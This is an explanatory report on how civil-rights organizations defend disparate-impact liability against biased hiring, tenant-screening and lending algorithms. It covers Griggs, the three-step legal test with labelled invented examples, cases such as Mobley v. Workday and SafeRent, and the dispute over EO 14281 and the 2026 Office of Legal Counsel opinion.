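# Civil-rights organizations' defense of disparate-impact liability for algorithmic decisions

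## What is disparate-impact liability, and who is defending it?

Disparate-impact liability is legal responsibility under United States civil-rights law for a neutral practice that causes unjustified harm to a protected group, even without proof that anyone intended the harm. A protected group shares a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Lawyers first won a case with the doctrine by challenging written tests that kept Black workers out of the better jobs at a power plant. Employers, lenders and landlords now use software to make many similar decisions, and several civil-rights organizations argue that the doctrine is the main legal way to challenge software that discriminates.

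Chiraag Bains, a civil-rights lawyer who served in the Biden White House, sets out the organizations' reasoning in a report for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. He argues that few developers build an AI system to discriminate, so a law that covers only intentional discrimination misses most of the harm. When a system does treat people differently because of race or sex, trade secrecy and the system's complexity can make that almost impossible to discover. The organizations are making this case while the federal government abandons the doctrine. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025 directs agencies to end its use as far as possible.

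### Impact and treatment

Disparate treatment, the older and more familiar kind of discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. It usually requires proof of intent, though a court can sometimes infer intent from the difference in treatment. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued by the attorneys general of 14 states in September 2026, gives the example of a policy barring women from being police officers.

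A disparate-impact case challenges a rule that applies to everyone but burdens one group more than others. Hinger, Mimbela and Morris (2025), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), imagine a school that suspends pupils who are often late. Its Asian American pupils tend to live furthest away, and their buses run late. The school may have intended only to encourage punctuality. The legal issue is whether it could protect class time in a way that burdens that group less, perhaps by redrawing the bus routes.

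The word "unjustified" is important here. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026) argues that a requirement the job really calls for remains lawful when no less discriminatory alternative exists, and that the law protects workers of every race and both sexes. Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment-discrimination law, from 2021 to 2025. The administration's Justice Department describes the doctrine differently. Quoting EO 14281, it objects to "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. Which description is right depends on how hard each step of the legal test is to satisfy in practice.

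The doctrine also catches some deliberate discrimination. The attorneys general write that examining effects closely can "smoke out well-disguised intentional discrimination", because a plaintiff who cannot prove motive may still prove harm. For algorithms, though, the organizations rely mostly on the doctrine's coverage of unintended harm.

### From *Griggs* to the statutes

The doctrine dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for any job above the lowest tier at a North Carolina plant. It had adopted the diploma rule in 1955 and added the tests, as Bains points out, on the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute on employment discrimination, took effect. Black applicants, whom the state had educated in segregated schools, met these requirements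 far less often than white applicants.

The appeals court had found no intention to discriminate, and the justices left that finding in place. They noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. Duke Power lost because it could not show that its diploma and test requirements were related to the work. Employees who had met neither requirement were already performing well in the departments concerned, and a vice president testified only that the company thought the requirements would improve the workforce generally. Chief Justice Warren Burger, a Nixon appointee, wrote for a unanimous Court that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation". He added that the act does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications and that it forbids preference for any group, "minority or majority".

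Spiropoulos, in *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action*, observes that the original 1964 text of Title VII did not provide for disparate-impact claims. Bains answers that its wording pointed strongly toward them, since it barred employers from classifying workers in ways that would "deprive or tend to deprive" them of opportunities because of race. Morenoff (2026), a critic of the doctrine, replies that the Court cited that provision only once, in a footnote, and did not explain it. The opinion partly supports him. Burger argued mainly from the act's purpose, and he gave "great deference" to the EEOC, which had already decided that ability tests must measure something the job requires.

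In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, which settled what the employment statute means and left critics to argue that the Constitution forbids it. Congress has not similarly amended the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which makes it unlawful to "make" housing "unavailable" because of race and other characteristics but does not mention neutral practices. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) formally interpreted the act to cover them in a 2013 rule. Two years later, as the National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC) recounts, the Supreme Court agreed in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. Housing claims therefore rest on the Court's reading of the statute and would survive the repeal of any HUD regulation.

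Of these areas, credit has the weakest legal basis for disparate-impact liability. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending without mentioning effects. Regulators read an effects test into it through Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the act, but the Supreme Court has recognized disparate-impact liability only in employment and housing, not in lending. Bains lists ECOA among the statutes that impose disparate-impact liability, but an agency can contest that claim more easily than the same claim about Title VII.

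### The three steps, with an invented example

Courts developed a three-step test from *Griggs* and later cases, and Congress adopted a version of it in 1991. The details, including who must prove what, vary between statutes, but Title VII provides the usual pattern.

Suppose an employer uses a résumé screener, a program that scores applications and passes some of them to a human recruiter. In one year, 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply, all with the basic qualifications for the job. The screener passes 500 of the white applicants and 300 of the Black applicants.

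In the **first step**, the plaintiff must show that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. She has to identify the screening tool and show its effect; a mostly white workforce is not enough on its own. Title VII relaxes this requirement when the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, which helps a plaintiff challenging a model that combines hundreds of variables into one score.

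The pass rates are 50% and 30%, so Black applicants pass at 60% of the white rate. Under the four-fifths guideline in the EEOC's 1978 hiring guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. The screener would have reached 80% if at least 400 Black applicants had passed. The four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb and does not define what is illegal. The Justice Department declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026.

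Courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. Bains gives the usual threshold as a probability below 5%, which corresponds to a gap of roughly two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation). With groups of this size, a gap of 20 percentage points is about nine standard errors. If the screener had passed five of ten white applicants and three of ten Black applicants, the ratio would still be 60%, but chance could easily explain the gap.

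The choice of comparison group can decide the case. The Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to compare the people selected with the people qualified for the job, not with the general population. Suppose the job in the example requires a license held by every white applicant but only 600 of the Black applicants, and everyone who passed the screener has one. The screener then passes half of the qualified applicants in each group, 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 300 of 600 Black applicants, so the case against it fails. The plaintiff would have to challenge the license requirement instead.

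In **step two**, the employer in the original example must prove that its practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", as the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* restates the standard. The natural evidence is a validation study, which checks whether people with higher scores do the job better. A vendor's assurance that its product finds strong candidates would be about as weak as the testimony of Duke Power's vice president. If the employer cannot prove business necessity, it loses, and the plaintiff does not have to propose a better alternative.

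Spiropoulos describes early decisions that put a heavy burden on employers to show that a practice was related to the job, and later ones that lightened it. The Justice Department now argues that an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose. Under that standard, a fairly modest correlation between score and performance might be enough, and the outcome of a case would depend mostly on the last step.

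Even if the employer's study is sound, the plaintiff can still win at **step three** by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning an available option that serves its legitimate needs with a smaller disparity. Her expert finds a second model that predicts job performance exactly as well as the first. It passes 450 Black applicants and the same number of white applicants as the first model.

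| Invented example | White applicants passed, of 1,000 | Black applicants passed, of 1,000 | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current screener | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Four-fifths mark | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Alternative model | 500 | 450 | 90% |

If the employer could use the second model and refuses, it is liable, even though it has proved that the first one works. It would be turning away 150 more Black applicants without hiring better employees. In a real case, the two sides would argue over whether the second model was "equally accurate" and "available", including whose measure of performance counts, what the model costs to run, and whether the employer had a fair chance to adopt it. If the second model picked noticeably worse employees, the plaintiff would probably lose, and the employer could keep a screener with a ratio of 60%.

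The alternative does not produce equal results either, and the law does not require it to. Its remaining gap of five percentage points meets the four-fifths threshold but is still statistically significant, at about 2.2 standard errors. The two measures can give different results when there are many applicants, and automated screeners handle very large numbers of them. If an employer processes enough applications, even quite small gaps become significant, and the later steps of the analysis have to separate the justified gaps from the rest.

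The employer may not keep the first model and lower the pass mark for Black applicants, because that would be disparate treatment. In *Ricci*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that before an employer takes race-conscious action to avoid disparate-impact liability, it needs "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The decision still lets employers consider, while designing a test, how to give everyone a fair opportunity.

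### Who can enforce it

Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring disparate-impact claims, though not under every law. The EEOC investigates complaints about employers and can sue. Burrows cites a 2021 case in which the agency won relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test with no proven relation to the job. Hinger and colleagues report that the EEOC announced in September 2025 that it would stop investigating disparate-impact complaints. HUD has the corresponding role in housing, as do financial regulators in credit.

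Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII without the agencies' help, although a worker must first file a charge with the EEOC. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private or state-law claims. But private plaintiffs often lack information. The rejected applicant in the invented example does not know that the screener passed 300 of 1,000 people like her, and an agency that can demand records can find that out much more easily than she can.

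Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers recipients of federal money, such as schools and hospitals, but only the federal government can enforce the disparate-impact regulations that agencies issued to implement it. The Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*, the notes to Bains's report, cites *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that private parties cannot sue under those regulations.

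State attorneys general can act under their own states' civil-rights laws, which a federal agency cannot repeal. The attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, said in guidance that disparate-impact protections remain in force and that they will continue to enforce them.

### The organizations

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a litigation organization, has the longest history with the doctrine. A bibliography in the North Carolina African American Heritage Commission's *Griggs v. Duke Power* lists a March 20, 1971, *Carolina Times* headline: "Landmark Job Bias Case Won by LDF". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also litigates, and it drafts model legislation on algorithmic discrimination.

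The ACLU has used disparate-impact claims in lawsuits against landlords who refuse to rent to anyone with an eviction record, even if the case is old or was dismissed. It also opposed the Department of Energy's attempt to drop its disparate-impact regulations.

The Leadership Conference, a coalition, contributes mainly through policy work and public education. Its Center for Civil Rights and Technology, which opened in September 2023, published Bains's report to prepare other civil-rights groups for debates about AI.

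The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) leads a coalition of fair-housing groups. It runs an enforcement program and a Responsible AI Lab, so it both litigates over biased lending and tenant-screening models and does technical research on them. NFHA publicly backed the 14 attorneys general on the day they issued their guidance (NFHA, 2026). Upturn, a smaller research and advocacy group, works on the technical side of the third step. In February 2024 it led a joint letter urging the Justice Department to use its civil-rights powers against algorithmic discrimination.

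## Is disparate impact the only way to reach a biased algorithm?

In *When Machines Discriminate*, his January 2026 report for the Leadership Conference, Bains calls disparate-treatment law "inadequate" against algorithmic bias and disparate-impact liability "indispensable". He does not quite claim that disparate impact is the only way to reach a biased algorithm, which leaves room for other laws to reach some cases. How many they can reach depends on where the bias comes from and what a plaintiff can prove about it.

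### The argument from unintentional bias

In the report's main chapter, *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, Bains traces much of the bias to training data. Such bias can arise without anyone intending to discriminate. Amazon trained a recruiting model on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce, and the model learned to mark down women's résumés. A health-care algorithm affecting millions of people used past spending to estimate medical need. Because the American health-care system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed.

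Design choices can also add bias. A lender might use ZIP codes to predict who will repay. Because American neighborhoods are still segregated, ZIP codes correlate with race and can act as a proxy for it. A developer might also sell a hiring tool built on one company's records to a company in a different industry, where it works badly for some groups.

Disparate-treatment law usually requires proof of intent, and secrecy or complexity can hide even a model's direct use of race or sex. Bains therefore concludes that people harmed by such models need a law based on results.

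His examples show that unintended bias happens, but not how often. It is reasonable to guess that most bias is unintended, since a company usually gains nothing by turning away good workers or borrowers. The premises show that disparate-treatment law misses a great deal of bias, but not that disparate impact is the only way to reach it, because some third kind of law might.

Bains also defends the doctrine by arguing that the risk of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to test their models before using them. This is plausible, but he adds that companies with biased models will lose out to competitors. If that reliably happened, companies would need less pressure from the courts.

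He also argues that a disparate-impact suit can expose intent. The plaintiff gains access to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. She may then learn that the model uses race and add a claim of disparate treatment.

### Four cases

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers using its hiring platform had turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He alleged that he applied for one of the jobs at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, U.S. District Court, N.D. California, 2024). He claimed both intentional discrimination and disparate impact.

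In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intent claims because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, but she let the impact claims proceed. The number and timing of the rejections, together with his allegation of biased training data, suggested to her that the software was rejecting him for "a factor other than his qualifications" (quoted in Law and the Workplace, 2024). This split outcome is good evidence for Bains, although it concerns only what a plaintiff must allege for a claim to proceed.

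Lin has since let most of the claims proceed. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 she held that the federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants, and that she dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. In June she let the amended California claims proceed. She also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

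In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the suit as a class action. More than 15,000 people had already joined a separate collective action over age discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's filings of November 10, which oppose class certification and ask Lin to break up the collective action. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also argues that applicants report the same rejections and lack of response from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

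Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Almost four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's software produces a disparity. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination without permission to amend, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and discovery has not revived them.

Mobley's lawyers come from private firms. The EEOC supported him early in the case, relying on guidance it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. AARP, which represents older Americans, has backed his disparate-impact theory, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

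*Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* fits the argument from unintentional bias more closely. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, had 16 years of perfect rent payments when SafeRent's screening score led a landlord to reject her rental application. The score did not properly count vouchers, through which housing authorities pay landlords about 73% of the rent. For example, an applicant who earns $1,800 a month cannot afford a $2,000 apartment on her own, but a voucher for 73% of the rent leaves her owing $540, which is 30% of her income.

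Black and Hispanic people hold a disproportionate share of vouchers, so the omission harmed them more. Bains describes the omission as a design flaw, and a plaintiff who had to prove a racial motive would have had little evidence. The court rejected SafeRent's defense that it only supplied scores and left the decisions to landlords. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting Louis in January 2023. SafeRent settled before trial for almost $2.3 million and agreed that outside experts approved by the plaintiffs would validate its future scores.

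In 2023, Open Communities, a fair-housing nonprofit, and a renter sued the property company Harbor Group and PERQ, which supplied its leasing chatbot. The chatbot was deliberately configured to reject people with housing vouchers. But the Fair Housing Act does not protect voucher holders as a group, so refusing them on purpose is not disparate treatment under the act. The plaintiffs had to argue that the policy fell more heavily on Black renters. Harbor Group settled and agreed to stop turning voucher holders away. Some states ban discrimination by source of income, and a renter there could challenge such a refusal directly.

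Of the organizations introduced earlier, only LDF has a recorded role in any of the four, and that dispute never reached court. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center accused Upstart, a company that uses AI to decide on student loans, of racial discrimination. The center calculated that a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay almost $3,500 more for a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University. After talks with the center and LDF, Upstart stopped using the average test scores at applicants' colleges and let the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model.

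The monitor found no proxies for race in Upstart's model, yet the model approved Black applicants at lower rates. An investigator looking for intent, or even for suspicious variables, would have cleared it. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes how the monitor then searched for a fairer model by trying every subset of the input variables and adjusting the settings that control training. Upstart's own measure of performance had a margin of uncertainty. The monitor treated any alternative within that margin as a reasonable substitute, and several fairer models qualified.

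Upstart accepted the monitor's advice about testing but refused to change the model, because it considered the loss of accuracy unacceptable. The monitor thought the loss "so small as to not be meaningful" and expected a court to agree. Upstart's position had some basis, since a difference too small to measure reliably may still be real, and a lender making many loans could lose money on it.

### Many equally accurate models

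The monitor's discovery was less lucky than it might seem, because for most prediction problems a developer can build many models that are about equally accurate. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. The models make about the same number of mistakes, but about different people.

Suppose a lender scores 100 men and 100 women, and 60 people in each group would repay a loan. Model A rejects 20 women who would repay and approves 20 men who would not. In each group, Model B rejects 10 people who would repay and approves 10 who would not.

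| Invented example | Men approved, of 100 | Women approved, of 100 | Mistakes, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 40 |

Each model is right 80% of the time and approves 120 people, of whom 20 will default. A lender that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer model B and may never notice that it could build such a model.

This matters at the third step of a disparate-impact case, where the plaintiff must identify a less discriminatory alternative. Courts reject speculative alternatives, and few plaintiffs have the data or the money to build an alternative model. Even with the company's cooperation, the Upstart monitor needed most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

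Black and colleagues, two of whom work at Upturn, would require a company to make a reasonable effort to find a fairer model before deploying one that has a disparate impact. In court, the company would have to prove it made that effort as part of its business-necessity defense, since a model is hardly "necessary" if an equally accurate but fairer one was easy to find.

The proposal has some basis in older law. After *Griggs*, several appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. But in 1975 the Supreme Court described showing an alternative as the plaintiff's task, and in 1991 Congress put that burden on plaintiffs in Title VII. HUD did the same for housing in 2013. A judge could still adopt the duty to search, but companies do not clearly have that duty today.

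Courts have not settled how well a less discriminatory alternative must perform. Some courts have required it to be "equally effective" in employment cases, while HUD rejected that standard for housing in its 2013 rule. This question was central to the Upstart dispute. If a court required exactly equal performance, a company could defeat many alternatives by showing that they perform slightly worse.

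Multiplicity also has technical limits. A fairer model of equal accuracy moves mistakes from one group to another, so there is little room for improvement when the original model makes few mistakes. If model A made four mistakes instead of 40, an equally accurate model could differ from it on at most eight decisions. A gap that shrinks on test data can also reappear among new applicants, so developers have to check a model's fairness as carefully as its accuracy.

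Some critics say that choosing between models based on their results for different racial groups is a form of affirmative action. Black and colleagues answer that the developer compares group outcomes without deciding anyone's application by race. They concede that training a model to equalize selection rates might be harder to defend.

### Other laws that reach some of the bias

A company that picks a variable because it excludes Black applicants is discriminating on purpose, even if the variable is not race. The National Law Review reports that before her 2024 ruling in *Mobley*, Judge Lin asked the lawyers who would be liable if a vendor knowingly supplied software that rejected every graduate of a historically Black college. That vendor could plausibly be liable under disparate-treatment law.

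Intent is harder to prove when a company learns of a disparity but keeps the model because it works. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means more than awareness of the consequences. Knowledge of a disparity can help prove intent, but a plaintiff usually needs more evidence.

Algorithms may make evidence of disparate treatment easier to find. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, propose sending invented applicants through automated systems, much as fair-housing groups have long sent human testers to landlords. If two applications differ only in race and the software consistently scores them differently, the tester has evidence of disparate treatment without needing internal emails. That weakens Bains's premise about secrecy, at least where testers can get access. Such testing would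 not have helped in the SafeRent case, where two voucher holders of different races could have received the same unfair score.

Consumer-protection law covers false claims about a product, and the ACLU has relied on it in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about hiring tests marketed as "bias free". The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute inaccurate information in reports that companies compile on them. A tenant could use it if a screening company attached a stranger's criminal record to her file. Neither law forbids a disparity as such, so a company that makes no promises about fairness and uses accurate records can still produce a score like SafeRent's.

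Disparate impact is broadly the main way to reach a biased algorithm, though not the only one. It is the one part of federal discrimination law that addresses the harm itself when the bias is unintended, the data are accurate and the harm falls on a protected group. In lending, even this route is uncertain because the doctrine has a weaker basis in ECOA.

### Can plaintiffs win?

Disparate impact is the main legal route, but it can be a hard one. The business-necessity defense may suit predictive models particularly well. Developers measure how well a model predicts something as they build it, so a company can already have statistics to present in court. Kim and Eisler expect companies to struggle to defend opaque models this way, because a company must explain why it needs the particular variables and weights. That seems optimistic, because an employer could argue that a sound validation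 study is enough even if no one can explain the scores.

The business-necessity defense is weaker when the model predicts the wrong thing. Amazon's recruiting model learned to match past résumés, which is different from finding good employees. The health-care algorithm used spending as a stand-in for medical need. A lender predicting default has a stronger defense because repayment is close to what it cares about. Against such a lender, the plaintiff's best hope is to show at the third step that a fairer model is available.

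The four examples also don't show that a court would hold a company liable for a biased algorithm after a full trial. SafeRent and Harbor Group settled, nobody sued Upstart, and Mobley has won only preliminary rulings. The rulings in *Mobley* and *Louis* did let claims against software vendors go forward. The settlements changed what companies do, but a company may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost of fighting it.

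Kim and Eisler argue that algorithms should make disparities easier to prove than human decisions do. A model applies the same criteria each time, whereas a manager may judge the same résumé differently on different days. An expert can run the model again on thousands of applications and compare the results by race. This first step requires only the inputs and outputs, not knowledge of the model's inner workings. Even chatbots that vary their answers show stable patterns over many runs. Kim and Eisler cite a study that found consistent racial and gender disparities when language models evaluated about 361,000 résumés.

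They add that a model is easier to identify as the practice that causes the harm. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action covering 1.5 million women because thousands of managers had made their own decisions. In *Mobley*, by contrast, Lin provisionally approved the age collective in 2025, calling Workday's recommendation system a "unified policy."

Workday's recent filings show how that advantage can shrink outside the laboratory. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says two firms built the three challenged features and trained them on different data. Each customer chooses which features to use and how to configure them, and recruiters make the final decisions. If Lin accepts this, the plaintiffs' case may look more like Wal-Mart, where thousands of managers made the decisions. The material the plaintiffs obtained in discovery also contains no data on age,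 so their expert could not analyze the effect on older applicants.

Kim and Eisler think existing discrimination law would work for algorithms if plaintiffs had the information they now lack, so they disagree with the many scholars and advocates who want new law. Applicants often do not even know that an algorithm scored them. The essay therefore recommends that employers, lenders and landlords report outcomes by protected group, and that regulators gain the power to audit them.

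Even with better information, fixing a disparity that a plaintiff has proved may require the company to take race into account. Kim and Eisler warn that the Supreme Court is increasingly hostile to such remedies.

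## How have the organizations answered EO 14281 and the federal rules that followed?

A president cannot repeal a statute, so EO 14281 works through enforcement and regulation. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order directs all agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws that include disparate-impact liability. It also calls for a review of pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that rely on the doctrine. It instructs the attorney general to repeal or amend the Title VI regulations that apply the doctrine to recipients of federal money.

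The organizations first answered that the statutes and the Supreme Court's decisions still stand. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said so within days. Katy Youker, who directs its Economic Justice Project, said that without disparate-impact liability, employers could reject applicants of color over any past arrest, or fire older workers under age limits, with no business justification. The arrest example is a good one, but an explicit age limit is disparate treatment and would stay illegal without the doctrine.

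The order charges that the doctrine presumes discrimination wherever outcomes differ, forces companies into racial balancing, and is unconstitutional.

### The presumption of discrimination

The presumption charge is most persuasive as a point about cost. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, argues in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that nearly every job requirement burdens some protected group. If so, the first step of the disparate-impact test filters out few cases, and employers routinely have to justify their requirements. The EEOC's 1978 guidelines then call for a validation study with 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. An employer might find it cheaper to adjust how many people it selects from each group than to defend a requirement.

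The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, a chapter of Bains's report, responds that a plaintiff must first show a significant disparity. It adds that companies acting in good faith "typically do not have a problem" proving business necessity, and that finding a workable alternative can be complicated and expensive for the plaintiff.

The organizations are right on the law, but their answer has a drawback. The easier it is for companies to defend themselves, the less effective the doctrine is against biased software. Requiring a significant disparity also does little to protect companies that screen very large numbers of applicants.

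### Racial balancing

The order says that disparate-impact liability "mandates, rather than proscribes, discrimination", as quoted in SHRM's *New Executive Order Seeks to Limit Disparate-Impact Liability*. The argument comes largely from Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*. In that case, New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam. Almost all who scored high enough to be promoted were white and none were Black, so the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Court held that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had passed, because the city had not properly checked whether the exam was job-related or whether a better alternative existed.

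Scalia went further, writing that the doctrine puts "a racial thumb on the scales" because employers must study the racial results of their policies and then make decisions because of those results. The government may not discriminate by race without an exceptionally strong justification, and he argued that it may not make private employers do so either.

The same reasoning applies to the fairness metrics AI developers use to compare a model's results across groups. One common metric compares selection rates, and a developer who picks the model with the most equal rates across racial groups is taking race into account. Suppose the two groups in the earlier lending example were white and Black applicants instead of men and women. Switching from Model A to Model B would cut white approvals from 80 to 60 and raise Black approvals from 40 to 60. Ten white applicants who would have repaid their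 loans would no longer be approved. The Office of Legal Counsel says that even a race-neutral act is intentional discrimination against the group "balanced down" if its purpose was to change the racial balance.

Lenders are making a similar argument in court. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule (Romero, 2026). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

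The organizations reply that removing an unjustified barrier is not racial balancing. The Leadership Conference points out that the doctrine does not demand equal results and that Title VII bans quotas. It adds that many algorithms do not choose between people. A model that values a family's home or predicts a patient's cancer risk can be wrong more often for one race, and a quota would make no sense in either case.

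The Legal Defense Fund's *HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), a comment opposing HUD's proposed repeal, argues that fixing such policies helps everyone they excluded, whatever their race. For example, a SafeRent score that counts housing vouchers properly is fairer to white voucher holders too, and nobody needs to know an applicant's race to calculate it.

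The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) makes a similar argument about credit in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). NFHA says the CFPB warned of racial balancing without giving an example from five decades of enforcement, and that lenders worried about disparate impact instead changed how they treated non-taxable income and criminal records. NFHA also says that removing a barrier disadvantages no one, because credit is not zero-sum.

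That last claim holds when a lender corrects a mistake, as SafeRent could, but not when it switches between Models A and B. The two models are equally accurate, and switching moves mistakes from one group to the other. The organizations need a different defense for that case.

The Leadership Conference relies on the legal scholar Reva Siegel's distinction between a policy with a race-conscious purpose and one that classifies people by race. Texas guaranteed places at its state university to the top 10% of students at every high school, partly to increase diversity. No Supreme Court justice questioned that plan in two later cases about the university's admissions. On this view, a lender may compare models by their effects on each group, as long as the model it picks applies the same rules to every applicant.

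The Office of Legal Counsel rejects that distinction, relying on a 2026 voting-rights decision, *Louisiana v. Callais*, and on Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a school-admissions case. The dissent suggests that some justices would welcome the argument, though a dissent is not law. The dispute about fairness metrics therefore depends heavily on whether the current Court still accepts using race-neutral means to pursue race-conscious aims.

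NFHA cites comments by the Consumer Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce as signs that lenders may stop testing for disparities for fear that the CFPB might treat any attempt to fix one as disparate treatment.

### The constitutional argument

The majority in *Ricci* did not decide whether disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution. Scalia wrote that the ruling had merely postponed the "evil day" when the Court would have to decide that question.

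The organizations answer mainly by citing *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 housing case in which the Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act, even though several briefs had argued that such liability was unconstitutional. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the doctrine had always been "properly limited in key respects"; for instance, a statistical gap alone does not prove a violation. The Leadership Conference cites the law professor Samuel Bagenstos, who infers that the majority did not have serious doubts about the doctrine's constitutionality. The act does not expressly mention disparate impact, he reasons, so a majority with such doubts could have read it to exclude that liability. The Leadership Conference also quotes civil-rights lawyers who wrote in May 2025 that no court had ever held the doctrine unconstitutional.

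The Office of Legal Counsel draws the opposite lesson from Kennedy's opinion. It reasons that if the doctrine avoids the constitutional problem only because of its limits, then a version without strong limits is unconstitutional. *Inclusive Communities* makes it hard to argue that the whole doctrine is invalid, but it leaves considerable room to narrow it.

### The Office of Legal Counsel's narrower Title VII

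Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the office whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as the EEOC interprets them. On June 9, 2026, the office answered that they are not constitutional under that interpretation. It kept the provisions but read them much more narrowly.

The opinion relies most on *Callais*. Congress had amended section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to ban certain discriminatory results. In *Callais* the Court held that the section applies only when the circumstances support a "strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". The office applies that reading to Title VII, where disparate impact would become a way to detect discrimination that was probably intentional.

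The office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school diplomas are related to the job. It requires the plaintiff to prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and then to offer an alternative that works equally well and costs no more. An alternative does not qualify if its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable".

This fits badly with *Griggs*, since Duke Power lost over a diploma requirement and aptitude tests. The office answers that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at the plant, where the company had segregated jobs by race. But the justices ruled against Duke Power without relying on discriminatory intent. The presumption is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 amendment, which makes the employer prove that its practice is job-related.

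The new reading would remove most of what the organizations want from the doctrine for algorithms. If an employer bought a screener with the same flaw as Amazon's recruiting model, nobody would have intended the result, and past hiring has at least a plausible connection to the job. Without a likely intention to discriminate, the employer would probably win, however large the gap between groups.

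A plaintiff could still win, but only if she showed the employer a model that was as good, cost no more and had a smaller racial gap, and the employer refused to switch. The office would then allow a court to infer intent. Model multiplicity makes such models easier to find, but the dispute over Upstart's model shows how readily a company can contest whether one is as good. An employer that did switch to reduce a racial gap would be acting to change the racial balance, which the same opinion calls intentional discrimination. The office does not explain how an employer could avoid both risks.

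The opinion leaves age discrimination aside because the Constitution does not subject age classifications to the same scrutiny as racial ones. Its argument therefore does not cover the age claims in *Mobley*.

The Leadership Conference answered Scalia in January, before the Court decided *Callais*, and its reply relies on older cases. An answer to the June opinion also has to explain why employment differs from voting. The 1991 amendment to Title VII offers one explanation. The office describes section 2's terms as vague, whereas Title VII sets out what each side must prove and does not require proof of likely intent.

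### Title VI and the missing plaintiff

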